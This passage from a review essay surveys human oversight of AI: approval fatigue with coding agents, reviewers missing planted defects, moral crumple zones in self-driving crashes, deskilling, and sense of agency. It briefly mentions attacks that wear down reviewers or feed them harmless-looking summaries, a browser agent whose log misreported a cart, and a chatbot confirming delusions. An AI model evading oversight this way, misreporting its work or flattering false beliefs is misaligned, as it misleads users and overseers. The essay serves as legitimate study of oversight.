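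Experiments show a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

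One set of experiments in their data used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI on several tasks. Two of the tasks came out in opposite ways:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the machine's. This hypothesis would explain why the bird-watchers could improve on an AI less accurate than they were. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

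These results are partly out of date because the experiments predate most work with AI agents. Many also used artificial tasks, and effects varied widely between experiments. Where AI has since become better than people at a task, the hotel-review result should be more common than the bird result, but the meta-analysis cannot confirm this.

### Supervising AI agents

Someone who supervises an AI agent may approve its steps one at a time, check the finished work, or do both. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, can ask its user for permission before it acts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because careful users would also approve 97% if the other 3% were dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands,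 but suggests that review can become a habit. It also reports that its automatic mode, which lets the agent work for longer without interruption, matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Since Anthropic sells the product and chose the measures, an independent test would be better evidence.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users face one request after another and stop paying close attention. It attributes this partly to design, because users see only what the agent displays about its own work. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks that tire reviewers out or give them harmless-looking summaries to approve.

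Approvals may matter less as users gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved steps automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned which moments deserve attention. However, a user who approves steps automatically can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if her judgement had not improved. The number of interruptions also doesn't show how many errors went uninterrupted.

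In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in code to count how many people would miss. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks each and an agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and had a defect that the checks did not catch in two. Although the instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, participants fixed the uncaught defect in only 28 of 71 usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

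Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code, so this doesn't prove that longer checking finds more defects. The effect of a recent failure is more suggestive, since participants found the silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks that came directly after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The groups are small, but a single success seems to have made participants relax. Better programmers found more silent defects, while people who used agents more often did not.

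Better displays help less than one might hope. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps as it goes. One participant wanted a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log recorded three items in the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. In another task, ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended in a wrong answer.

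Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process, so a sensible-looking list of steps can reassure someone about a step that went wrong. The study had only twelve participants, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

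### When review works

Review works better when a failure is easy to see. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse, and the coding study supports her, since participants readily noticed defects that made the checks fail. It also works better when the reviewer knows something the machine doesn't. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give the example of an invented reference in a scientific paper. It has authors, a title, a journal and a year, so a reader can't tell it from a real one by studying the page, however carefully, but he can search for the cited paper.

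Designers can also make people decide before they see the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 participants. These designs reduced the tendency to follow wrong advice more than explanations alone did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

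Deciding first has other drawbacks. The clerk has to judge each payment from scratch, which takes up most of the time the software was supposed to save. She may also stick to her first answer when the software is right, adding to the 29 wrongly overturned decisions. A bank could limit these drawbacks by hiding the software's answer for only a sample of payments. An agent's user cannot write the whole program first, but she could write a few tests before reading the agent's code. Neither of the agent studies examined this.

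More frequent checks do not make up for poor ones. Li and colleagues suppose that each step of a long task is correct with a probability of at least 0.95, provided the earlier steps were. The probability that 13 steps in a row are correct is then at least 0.95¹³, or about 0.51. A designer who wants at least even odds of no errors between checks should therefore place one every 13 steps, or eight in a task of 100 steps. If each check repairs an error with a probability of 0.99 and never spoils correct work, the chance that at least one check leaves an error behind is at most 3.8%.

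Participants in the coding study fixed about 40% of silent defects. With 0.40 in place of 0.99, the same formula guarantees only a 6% chance that all eight checks end with correct work. Li and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations. This result supports their insistence that organisations measure how well a check works in the setting where they will use it.

### Moral crumple zones

When a supervisor misses an error, she is an obvious person to blame, because she was there and had the power to stop it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who had little control over the system but absorbs the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and the company behind it. This differs from a responsibility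 gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed, because the operator takes more blame than she deserves. Li and colleagues warn that this can happen when operators lack adequate evidence, time and powers.

Uber's crash in Tempe, Arizona, partly fits this description. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the company's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept reclassifying her and did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. When it finally identified an emergency, it delayed its response for one second because Uber wanted to avoid needless hard braking. Uber had also disabled the car maker's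 own emergency braking during automated driving and cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

Vasquez had been looking at her phone. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, but it also criticised Uber for assessing safety inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. In 2019 a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

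Vasquez was at fault, and an attentive driver could probably have prevented the death, so she differs from the innocent operators in Elish's clearest cases. But 35 years earlier Bainbridge had called it humanly impossible to keep watch for unlikely failures, and Uber gave that job to one person, alone at night. Uber had also removed the second crew member and the second braking system, either of which might have made up for her lapse. The death had several causes, but only Vasquez faced criminal punishment for it.

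A jury in Miami spread the blame more widely in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025). In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and exaggerated what it could do. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, about $43 million of it owed by Tesla, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

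Some of the contrast comes from the type of case. A civil jury can divide responsibility into percentages, but a criminal court decides whether each defendant is guilty, and prosecutors first have to bring a charge. The Miami jury held the driver mainly responsible, but did not accept that his inattention excused the company that designed the system he was supposed to supervise. Other juries may see similar facts differently.

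### Whether required oversight protects bad systems

Ben Green applied this kind of criticism to government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies give a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. For example, if somebody objects that a program for detecting benefit fraud is unreliable, the agency can answer that an official makes the final decision. If the official then approves a wrong accusation, the agency and the company that sold the program can blame her.

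Green wanted to require agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is appropriate for the decision at all and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight they propose. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan democratically.

Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, raises a related worry about weapons. Suppose testers find that operators wrongly distrust targeting software whenever lights flash in a corner of the screen. The developers remove the lights, and the operators then correctly agree with the software more often. Each such change makes the system more accurate, but also makes it easier for operators to accept whatever the software recommends. Davidovic doubts that they still exercise meaningful control, and argues that pretending they do distracts people from better safeguards.

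One reply to Green is that he may be comparing human oversight with the wrong alternative. Vaccaro and colleagues note that full automation is sometimes ruled out for legal, ethical or safety reasons. An agency must then choose between an official with software and an official without it, and on average people did better with AI than alone. This is fair for useful software, but it does not answer Green's complaint that the promise of oversight leads agencies to adopt bad software.

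Li and colleagues accept that a human check may fail and may even add errors. They still think people or institutions must set a system's goals and decide when to change them, even if machines do all the routine checking. This is compatible with most of Green's proposal, since he also wants people to make the important decision before the system runs. They disagree more sharply with anyone who treats a final human signature as a safeguard in itself.

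The experiments also mostly concern people who review a stream of outputs without knowing which are wrong. An official reviewing a complaint is in a better position because she knows where to look and may have information that the software never had, such as a letter showing that the claimant reported a new job on time. Green's evidence counts less against this kind of review. The official still needs enough time to read the letter and the power to change the decision, and the claimant needs to know that she can complain.

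## What delegating to machines does to skill and judgement

A reviewer may miss a machine's error because she has lost the skill to spot it, never learned it, or has it but didn't use it. Suppose software has checked a bank's invoices for forgeries for the past five years. A clerk who used to recognise forgeries by eye may have got worse at it from lack of practice. A colleague who joined after the software arrived may never have learned how. Another colleague can still recognise them, but he accepts whatever the software decides without forming a view of his own. All three would let the same forged invoice through, but the clerk needs practice, the newcomer needs teaching, and the third only needs to examine the invoices himself.

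### Skills that fade

Much of the recent debate about fading skills concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Randomised trials show that doctors find more adenomas when software marks suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when doctors who are used to such software work without it. They used records from four Polish centres and 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months or so before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for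 the patients' age and sex.

This design cannot establish that the software caused the fall, because there was no comparison group of doctors who never received it. Anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, mentions the season and the mix of patients. The workload also rose, from 795 examinations in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one (with and without AI), so the doctors may have been more hurried.

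Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors had kept practising without it, in 648 of those 1,382 examinations. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark a growth, and searched less actively when it was off. That would make them more like the clerk who no longer looks than the one who has forgotten how. In The Hospitalist, a medical publication, the researchers say the fall points to "a genuine change in behavior" and was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. This difference between centres is weak evidence, because a centre with unusually good results in one period will tend to do less well in the next by chance alone.

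A later study in Norway found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before | With AI | After |
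|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. This study had no comparison group either, and two of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. The results also don't rule out a modest loss. For experienced doctors, they are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish results are compatible with an 11% to 47% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. These ranges overlap, so the studies conflict less than their headlines suggest.

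Some parts of a skill may last longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still handle the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely did so. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. Supervisors rely on skills like these when they take over from a machine.

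### Skills that never form

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is stronger, because it includes randomised experiments. Researchers choose at random who gets the AI, so the two groups should otherwise be alike, and a difference between them can be attributed to the AI.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports a mathematics experiment with about a thousand high-school pupils. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of this kind of research, pupils who could use a chatbot built on GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without the chatbot. The review warns that such trials randomise access to the tool, not how pupils think while using it. It is plausible that the pupils learned less because they let the chatbot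 do the thinking, but the trial did not establish this. The trial also covered only one subject and a model that is now old.

Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) found a similar loss among adults. In the study, 52 people, mostly professional or freelance programmers, completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which the paper reports as a 17% gap, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The typical participant ran into three errors during the tasks without AI and one with it, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors taught people how the library works.

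People used the assistant in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
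| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Participants chose their own pattern of AI use, so this table is a poor basis for advice. Those who asked about concepts may have been more eager to learn in the first place, and the groups are tiny. Only the overall comparison between people with and without AI supports a causal claim, and it covers only about an hour's work and a quiz taken immediately afterwards. Someone who needed Trio for her job might later go back and learn it properly.

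These results are awkward for employers because beginners also seem to gain the most from AI in the short run. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) describes three randomised field experiments with 4,867 professional developers. An AI assistant raised the number of tasks they completed by about 26% on average, and by more for the less experienced. A manager who looks only at output would therefore give the assistant first to less experienced developers, who have the most left to learn.

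### Judgements that people stop forming

Someone may also keep a skill but stop using it. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues looked for signs of this in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), a survey in which 319 knowledge workers described 936 times they had used AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in themselves reported more.

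Shen and Tamkin point out that surveys like this one are observational and may not capture causal effects. People may trust AI most with easy tasks, which need little thought anyway, and they may misremember how hard they thought. The automation-bias experiments are better evidence that a machine's answer can replace a person's own, but they mostly concern questions with a correct answer.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied what people hand over in ordinary life, including questions about what they value. They had a language model classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really hers, or her actions do not fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals any of this directly, so they mostly measured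 the potential for it:

- *Reality distortion potential* means that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. In severe cases Claude confirmed delusions, such as a user's belief that intelligence services were following him.
- *Value judgement distortion potential* means that the user hands moral judgements to the chatbot, for example by asking whether her partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
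- *Action distortion potential* means that the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values. Some users asked for every message to a romantic interest, and received the exact words along with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them.

Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, gives these approximate rates in its own account of the study:

| Potential for distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
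|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of the reality kind. The rates also depend heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

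In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average in all three categories. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had actually made judgements or taken actions against their own values. Some had sent a message Claude wrote and regretted it at once. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. This is a problem for companies that use ratings to train chatbots. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score replies in training, and found that selecting the replies it scored highest did not much change how often replies were disempowering.

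Transcripts leave out most of what would show whether someone has given up her judgement, including what she values, what she thought about before she opened the app, and what she did after she closed it. A woman who asks for a break-up message and replies "perfect" may have spent a month deciding to leave. A transcript of Brad Smith using his chat app could look similar. Transcripts also cannot show whether a user has lost the ability to decide or is merely not using it at the time.

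Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that the potential had been realised. They found them for false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. They think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. However, their classifier also produces false positives. When they looked for users who treated Claude as a master, it flagged some who had ordered Claude to call *them* master. The potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in the rated conversations, but this could reflect a change in who gives ratings.

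### The case for delegating

People have always delegated work so that they could do something else, so the effects of delegation include what they do instead. If software writes the essay comments that used to fill a teacher's evenings, she can spend the next lesson helping pupils use them. She may get slower at writing comments, but she has more say over how she teaches. Viberg and colleagues argue that automation can increase people's agency in this way, even for some tasks that nobody oversees, though they acknowledge that it is unclear how best to use the time saved. A school could just as easily use it to give her larger classes.

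Using AI to learn does not have to mean learning less, either. Bastani and colleagues gave some pupils a different version of the chatbot, which offered hints that teachers had helped to write and did not give away the answer. This version largely removed the loss on the exam. For programmers, *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes a study by Sankaranarayanan that compared people who used AI freely with people who used it in a way structured to support learning. The two groups were equally productive while they built a program. When they later had to maintain it without AI, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, compared with a still high 39% of the structured group.

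Given these results, the learning experiments show that a chatbot that gives answers on demand can harm learning, not that AI in general does. But pupils and programmers can usually open an ordinary chatbot as well, and many will prefer one that does the work for them.

Some people argue that certain skills are not worth keeping. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful because they will stop using their memories. People probably did get worse at memorising long poems, but few would give up writing to get that ability back. Calculators prompted similar worries about arithmetic.

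Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, answer that AI differs from writing and calculators in three ways. A calculator replaces one narrow function, whereas AI can replace judgement. Companies often design AI products to keep people using them, which nobody did with calculators. And a personalised AI system builds a model of its user while she gets less practice. The argument about judgement is the strongest, but it applies only to people who use AI in place of their own judgement. Someone who asks a chatbot to convert a recipe from ounces to grams is using it as a calculator. The other two differences depend on how companies build and sell their products, and Margondai and colleagues accept that the last does not apply to systems that remember nothing about their users.

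### When giving up a skill reduces autonomy

Sharma and colleagues think that losing a skill disempowers a person only if she needs it to see the world accurately, to judge by her own values or to act on them. For example, they do not think a person loses any power over her life when she can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS.

This seems right as long as the GPS works, but if it fails at sea, the sailor will badly want the skill she gave up. Margondai and colleagues note that people relearn things much faster than they first learned them, so a faded skill is seldom gone for good. But relearning takes time, which an emergency may not allow. A test for autonomy therefore needs two criteria. Giving up a skill reduces a person's autonomy if she needs it to judge what the machine gives her or to work out what she wants. It also reduces her autonomy if, were the machine unavailable, she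 could not manage some other way before she lost something important to her.

Most people lose little autonomy by leaving arithmetic to a calculator, since they can estimate whether an answer is roughly right and find another calculator. Navigation is a less clear case. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which people who had relied more on GPS over their lifetimes had poorer spatial memory when they navigated without it, a pattern that also appeared in a three-year follow-up. Poorer spatial memory does little to reduce the autonomy of a city driver, who can ask a passer-by for directions, but it could greatly reduce a mountain guide's.

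A programmer who supervises AI agents needs to be able to find errors in code, because otherwise she has to trust that their code is correct. Someone who has an agent build a website for his chess club hardly needs that skill, because he can see whether the site works.

Personal decisions are the hardest to hand over without loss. If a clerk stops checking invoices, somebody else can still find out whether each one is forged. But whether a man should leave his wife depends partly on what he cares about, and if he no longer asks himself that, he has nothing against which to check the chatbot's answer. Asking for advice, as people have always done with friends, becomes a loss only when the advice replaces his own view instead of helping him form one.

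Some skills are worth keeping even though losing them would not reduce anyone's autonomy in this sense. A doctor who gets worse at finding adenomas may run her own life just as well, but her patients suffer, so their interests should determine how much she practises.

People can also give up a skill autonomously, as when someone hires an accountant and happily forgets how to do her taxes. Margondai and colleagues doubt that people usually delegate to AI this way. They think people hand over abilities gradually, without noticing, and may come to prefer their dependence. If so, users' contentment would be weak evidence that they gave up the skill autonomously, a problem that endorsement accounts of autonomy already face. Margondai and colleagues have not tested this theory, however, and preferring help does not by itself show that something has gone wrong. Smith, for example, has good reason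 to prefer his app to typing every word. A more informative test would be to have people work without the AI for a month, where they can, and then ask whether they want it back.

### Practising without the machine

After the Polish study, experts called for doctors to practise regularly without AI, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The idea is sensible, but the Polish doctors were already doing something close to it. Nearly half of their examinations in the later period were unaided, and their detection rate still fell. If the software did cause the fall, unaided days were not enough to prevent it. The Norwegian doctors, who spent the last phase entirely without the software, did not get significantly worse, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show whether a long break works better than alternate days.

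Unaided work may do little for skill without feedback. A doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out, so she can keep making the same mistake. One alternative is to let the person practise and have the AI assess the result. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 participants practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures, a large effect. A hospital could try something similar by having doctors mark growths on recorded examinations before the software shows its own marks. Whether that would protect an experienced doctor's skill is unknown, since the trial studied people improving a skill rather than maintaining one.

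Organisations would also have to ensure that the practice was unaided. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after stricter instructions. These were paid online workers with little reason to care about learning, so doctors might comply more often. At the Polish centres, the software switched off automatically on the days without AI, so compliance did not depend on self-discipline. A hospital that did the same could compare its doctors' unaided detection rates from year to year, and might notice a decline before it came to light through a patient's cancer diagnosis.

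## How people come to feel that an action is their own

A doctor who removes a growth that software marked on her screen may feel that she found it, or that the software did. People rarely doubt their sense of agency when they act with their own bodies, but it becomes less certain when a machine does part of the work. Psychologists have studied it in people who act through autopilots, robots and BCIs.

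### Prediction, context and later judgement

Chris Frith and colleagues proposed an influential explanation, the comparator model, in the early 2000s. Dutta (2025), in *Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Sense of Agency*, traces it back to theories of how the brain controls movement. Suppose a woman reaches for a light switch. According to the model:

1. Her brain sends a command to the muscles of her arm and keeps a copy of it.
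2. It uses the copy to predict what she will see and feel as the arm moves.
3. It compares this prediction with the signals that arrive from her eyes, skin and joints.
4. If they match, she feels that she moved her arm. If the feedback is late or different, the feeling weakens.

Prediction also dulls the sensations people produce themselves, which is why they cannot tickle themselves. If a robot arm relays the person's movement with a delay, the touch can tickle more.

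The model includes a second comparison, between the goal and the result. If the bulb has blown, the woman's arm moves as predicted but the room stays dark. She feels that she moved her arm but knows that she did not light the room. Dutta connects the match between prediction and feedback with the *feeling* of agency, which needs no reflection. The match between goal and result produces the *judgement* of agency, the explicit conclusion "I did that".

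People also use context to judge whether an action was their own, sometimes after the event. The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that we infer we caused an action when we thought of it just beforehand, the thought fits what happened, and we see no other cause. He and Thalia Wheatley tested this in 1999 by having a participant and an accomplice move a cursor together over a picture of small objects while the participant heard words through headphones. The accomplice sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular object. Participants were more inclined to say they had intended the stop if they heard the object's name a few seconds before it than if they heard the name half a minute before or just after.

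Many researchers now combine the two ideas. They think the brain weighs all the available evidence, including predictions, sensations and beliefs, according to how reliable each kind is. This would explain why someone who presses a disconnected "close" button in a lift just before the doors shut may feel that she shut them.

### Intentional binding

People asked whether they caused something may report what they think must be true. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and colleagues described an indirect measure, intentional binding. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and uses an on-screen clock to report when each happened. The two events seem closer together when she presses the key voluntarily than when a magnetic pulse to her brain makes her finger move. In a simpler version, participants estimate the delay in milliseconds. Researchers have taken a shorter estimate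 as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

Bruno Berberian and colleagues applied this measure to automation in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012). Participants supervised a simulated aircraft with different autopilot settings. As the autopilot did more, participants reported less control and binding weakened.

Researchers dispute whether binding measures agency. Woolford and Suzuki review several reasons for doubt in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026). In a 2019 experiment by Suzuki and others, participants showed the same shortening when they only watched a virtual copy of their own arm press a button. Other researchers found that binding depends on how likely the first event is to have caused the second, not on whether anyone intended it. Kong also notes in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026) that binding often fails to correlate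 with what people say about their agency.

Woolford and Suzuki tested binding with 46 students in 23 pairs. Each student held a motorised arm that moved a cursor, pressed a virtual button with it, and estimated the delay before a tone. In some blocks the student worked alone. In others the student shared the cursor with a partner, either the other student or a computer. The cursor stayed midway between the two partners' positions, and the motor pulled the student's hand towards it. The computer picked a button at random and never switched, so it largely dragged the student along. At the end, students rated from −3 to +3 how far they agreed that they had pressed the button intentionally. The time estimates come from the 41 students who could reliably tell short delays from long ones when working alone.

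| Who moved the cursor | Felt agency | Estimate for 300 ms | Estimate for 500 ms | Estimate for 700 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 2.57 | 314 ms | 489 ms | 682 ms |
| Student and computer | −2.24 | 341 ms | 491 ms | 632 ms |
| Two students | 0.24 | 387 ms | 507 ms | 661 ms |

Students felt much less agency when the computer took over, but their overall time estimates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Woolford and Suzuki attribute this to the computer's smooth movement, which let students predict when the button would go down even though they had little control over it. If so, binding reflects how predictable an event is. However, students' estimates also bunched towards the middle when they shared the cursor. This suggests that they judged time less precisely, which is hard to detect by comparing averages.

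Binding did vary between people in the human pairs. Relative to their own estimates when alone, the 22 students who said they had pressed the button intentionally gave shorter estimates than the 19 who said they had not. The 22 also tended to lead the movement.

These results make Berberian's harder to interpret. Participants who used more automation may have shown weaker binding because they felt less agency, or because they could not tell exactly when the autopilot would act. Their direct reports of lower control do not have this ambiguity, and match the students' reports about the computer. But a computer that drags someone's hand is an extreme case of automation. In an earlier experiment, participants worked with a robot that could give way to them, and binding was weaker with the robot than with a human partner.

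### Acting without moving

Someone who acts through a BCI gets little or none of the usual feedback from muscles and joints. If that feedback is essential, BCI users should feel less agency. In *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (2021), Caspar, De Beir and colleagues had 30 people press a key, first with their own finger and then with a robotic hand, which they moved by imagining a movement of their right hand while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. Each press produced a tone after a short delay. The 27 people whose results counted gave about the same average estimate of the delay with either hand.

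Caspar and colleagues concluded that missing bodily feedback had not reduced agency. The average estimates were equal, but participants gave shorter estimates with their own hand than with the robotic hand when the delay was shortest (210 ms against 290 ms) and longer ones when it was longest (624 ms against 541 ms). The robotic-hand estimates show the same bunching towards the middle that Woolford and Suzuki found. The study also had no condition in which the key went down without the participant willing it, and Caspar and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot say how much agency the robotic hand produced.

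Participants' direct ratings are more informative. Participants tended to feel more control over the robotic hand when the decoder had classified their brain activity more accurately in training, although nobody had told them how accurate it was. The correlation was 0.44, and it was 0.30 in a second study with 30 new people. Accuracy thus accounted for about 19% and 9% of the variation in felt control, so participants had only limited insight into how well the decoder worked for them.

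They may have got this insight just by watching the hand. With a better decoder, it moved more often when they wanted it to. Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, separated what the decoder detected from what people saw. Fifteen participants moved a cursor left or right by imagining clenching the hand on that side. In some trials the software delayed the cursor, reversed it or moved it at random. After each trial, participants said whether they had felt in control.

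| What the cursor did | Trials in which participants felt in control |
|---|---|
| Followed the decoded command at once | 84% |
| Followed it 3.75 seconds late | 58% |
| Moved the opposite way | 20% to 34%, depending on the delay |
| Moved at random | 39% on average |

The decoder identified the imagined hand about equally well in all these conditions, so its accuracy cannot explain the differences. Participants' sense of agency depended on how much of the time the cursor moved in the direction they intended. When a randomly moving cursor happened to go the right way, they tended to feel that they had moved it. Individuals varied a great deal, however, and these were beginners using a slow device. Delays of up to a second did not detectably change their sense of agency, whereas a few tenths of a second can weaken agency over ordinary movements.

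*Sense of agency for intracortical brain-machine interfaces* (2022), by Andrea Serino and colleagues, reports a similar experiment with a single expert participant, a 27-year-old man whose spinal cord injury had left him unable to move his hands. An implant recorded from his motor cortex, a decoder identified the movement he was attempting, and a sleeve of electrodes stimulated his forearm muscles. In 640 trials he tried to open or close his hand, or to bend or straighten his thumb. The sleeve then moved his real hand in either the decoded movement or its opposite. A screen hid the hand from him, but he could still partly feel it. A virtual hand on the screen also showed either the decoded movement or its opposite. After each trial he said whether he had generated the movement.

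He consistently answered yes when both hands made the decoded movement and no when both made the opposite one. When only one hand was right, his answers varied, and it made little difference which one. So vision did not dominate his answers as it had the beginners', perhaps because he could feel his hand move.

In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these trials to explain why the man's answers varied. Electrical activity in his motor cortex rose and fell about eight times a second. Its position in this cycle about a quarter of a second before the movement helped to predict whether he would say yes. He had not yet seen or felt anything at that point, so his answer cannot have depended only on a later judgement, which counts against a purely Wegnerian account. However, the finding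 is a correlation in one man and does not establish that the rhythm produces the feeling.

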